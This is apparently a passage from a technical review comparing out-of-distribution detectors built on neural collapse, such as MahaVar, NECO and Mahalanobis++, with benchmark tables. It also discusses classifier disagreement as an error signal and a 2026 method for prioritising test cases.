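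Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add the variance of the distances across all classes. A familiar input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An unfamiliar input tends to be moderately far from everything. Their score is

$$-\min_c d_c+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

If collapse is complete and K is the distance between any two of the C class means, a familiar input's feature has a squared Euclidean distance of 0 to its own class mean and K² to each of the others. The variance of these C squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². For a feature equally far from all the means, the variance is 0.

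Kim and Yoon prove that familiar features keep a high variance if they lie within K/2 of their own class mean. This is a strong assumption because it means the nearest-class-centre rule classifies every familiar input correctly, whereas even good networks get around a fifth of ImageNet test images wrong. Kim and Yoon explicitly drop the assumptions of self-duality and of agreement between the rule and the linear classifier.

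In the ideal case, the variance measures the same thing as NECO. Measure features and class means from the global mean, rescale the features to length 1, and let the class means form a simplex with vectors of length R. The squared distance to class c is then 1 + R² − 2h·μ_c, so only the dot products vary between classes. They average to zero, and because a simplex is spread evenly, the sum of their squares depends only on how much of the feature lies in the directions the simplex spans. The result is

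$$\mathrm{Var}_c\,\|h-\mu_c\|^2=\frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\text{NECO}(h)^2$$

A feature halfway between two class means lies entirely within those directions, so neither the variance nor NECO can distinguish it from a typical cat. MahaVar also uses the smallest distance, which can. On ImageNet, the variance alone reached an AUROC of only 59.9%, against 87.8% for the smallest distance and 88.6% for the two together. The formula is only a rough guide to how the two detectors compare in practice, because real networks are far from the ideal case and MahaVar computes Mahalanobis distances from uncentred features.

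Kim and Yoon tested many detectors on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent. The ImageNet figures are averages over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, and the CIFAR figures are for a ResNet-18.

| Detector | What it uses | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | Class scores | 80.8 / 66.4 | 89.9 / 51.3 | 78.7 / 79.9 |
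| NCI | Angle to the predicted class's weight vector | 83.9 / 62.9 | 90.4 / 49.9 | 81.4 / 77.8 |
| NCI with filter | The same angle and the feature's length | 85.2 / 57.4 | 90.4 / 49.9 | 81.4 / 77.8 |
| KNN | Distance to nearby training features | 83.4 / 63.1 | 91.8 / 45.7 | 78.4 / 78.7 |
| ViM | Class scores and the part of the feature outside the main directions | 85.9 / 54.7 | 90.1 / 57.5 | 79.2 / 77.9 |
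| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class mean | 80.2 / 62.9 | 88.1 / 66.5 | 66.9 / 90.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ | The same, after rescaling features to length 1 | 87.8 / 47.4 | 90.8 / 49.6 | 82.8 / 70.3 |
| MahaVar | The same, plus the variance across classes | 88.6 / 44.7 | 91.1 / 45.6 | 83.8 / 68.0 |

MahaVar has the highest AUROC on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but KNN does better on CIFAR-10. Rescaling the features matters far more than the variance term, which adds about one point of AUROC to Mahalanobis++. With rescaled features, plain Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean reached 87.4% on ImageNet. A network that applied the nearest-class-centre rule to such features would already compute this distance, which is a good detection score, but would discard it after choosing a class.

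The benchmark doesn't include NECO, and the two papers use different unfamiliar datasets, so their figures can't be used to rank the detectors. Both papers report results for ViM on a ResNet-18, which allows a rough comparison. NECO's AUROC is 1.3 points above ViM's on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points above on CIFAR-100. MahaVar's is 1.1 points above ViM's on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 points above on CIFAR-100.

### Does stronger collapse help detection?

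Ben Ammar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas and others, who found that collapsed networks detect unfamiliar inputs better and that rescaling features to length 1 speeds up collapse. Ben Ammar's group found that the features of unfamiliar inputs became more nearly perpendicular to the class means during training, which fits the earlier results.

Kim and Yoon's results hint that the variance term helps more when the features have enough dimensions for the class centres to form a simplex, which takes 999 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The term added 1.2 points of AUROC each for the ResNet-50 (2,048 dimensions) and the Swin-B transformer (1,024), but only 0.3 for ViT-B (768). The three networks also differ in design and training, so these results can't establish that the number of dimensions is the reason.

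Collapse can also hinder detection, which needs familiar features to collapse and unfamiliar ones not to. Hui and colleagues constructed a network whose last feature has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, so it collapses for every input. If the classes were cats, dogs and birds, a truck's feature would lie exactly on one of their means. Its distance to the nearest mean would be zero, its NECO score would be as high as any cat's, and no detector that uses only this feature could detect the truck. Cluster leaping is a mild version of this in ordinary networks. The features of attacked images land close to the wrong mean in angle, and only their unusual lengths and wider scatter distinguish them from those of clean images.

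Measuring collapse on the training data isn't enough to predict how well a network will detect unfamiliar inputs. A clean test would vary the strength of collapse in one type of network while holding its accuracy fixed. The studies by Ben Ammar and colleagues and by Kim and Yoon compare detectors without varying the networks' training in this way.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

When the network and the nearest-class-centre rule pick different classes, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement might help flag the network's mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how well it predicts those mistakes, but known agreement rates limit how well it could work.

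If a network and the nearest-class-centre rule disagree on a share D of inputs and the network is wrong on a share E, disagreement can flag at most D/E of the network's errors. Ben-Shaul and Dekel's CIFAR-10 network disagreed with the rule on 0.37% of test images and was wrong on 19%, so disagreement could flag at most 2% of its errors. On CIFAR-100 the limit is 11%. Applying the rule at the layer before pooling, where disagreement on CIFAR-10 was 10.2%, could flag up to 54% of the errors, but it would also flag images that the network classified correctly and the rule got wrong.

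The classifier and the nearest-centre rule should disagree more often on unfamiliar inputs, whose features often lie near the centre of the simplex, where all the borders meet. In the earlier example with class means at −1 and 1 and a classifier border at 0.02, the two rules disagree on 0.3% of familiar features. If unfamiliar features follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the rules disagree on about 4% of them, over ten times as often. An alarm based on disagreement would still miss 96% of the unfamiliar inputs. Distance measures avoid this problem because they depend on how far a feature is from the class means, even when both rules pick the same class.

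The closest published work is *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It uses disagreement between different versions of one network to rank unlabelled test inputs, so that people checking them by hand find the network's mistakes early.

1. Save versions of the network throughout training and discard the first 10%.
2. For each version, measure how evenly the weight vectors are spread, using the standard deviation of the cosines between them. Choose 30 versions whose values differ as much as possible, always including the final one.
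3. For each test input, compute how much the predicted probabilities in these versions differ, on average, from those of the final version.
4. Add a term that is larger when the final version's two highest probabilities are close together, and rank the inputs by the total.

The table shows how well the rankings did on a scale where 1 means that all the mistakes come first. TDPR is an earlier method that also follows predictions during training.

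| Data and network | Random order | Largest probability | TDPR | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.528 | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.519 | 0.909 | 0.871 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.561 | 0.886 | 0.877 | 0.904 |
| News topics, transformer | 0.541 | 0.828 | 0.862 | 0.898 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 0.574 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.844 |

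The method improves on the largest probability slightly for images and considerably for text. Across 14 combinations of data and network, it ranked mistakes significantly better than each of the 12 methods it was compared with. On attacked images, however, TDPR did slightly better on average (0.946 against 0.937).

This is good evidence that unstable predictions during training point to errors, but it is little evidence about the nearest-class-centre rule, because the score doesn't use class means or distances. Neural collapse is used only in choosing the 30 versions, and they are chosen for variety in weight geometry, not closeness to collapse. The choice helps on harder data. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the top 5% of ranked inputs included 234 different kinds of mistake (pairs of true and predicted class) without steps 2 and 4, 321 with step 2, and 346 with both. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10,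 the figures were 56, 57 and 57.
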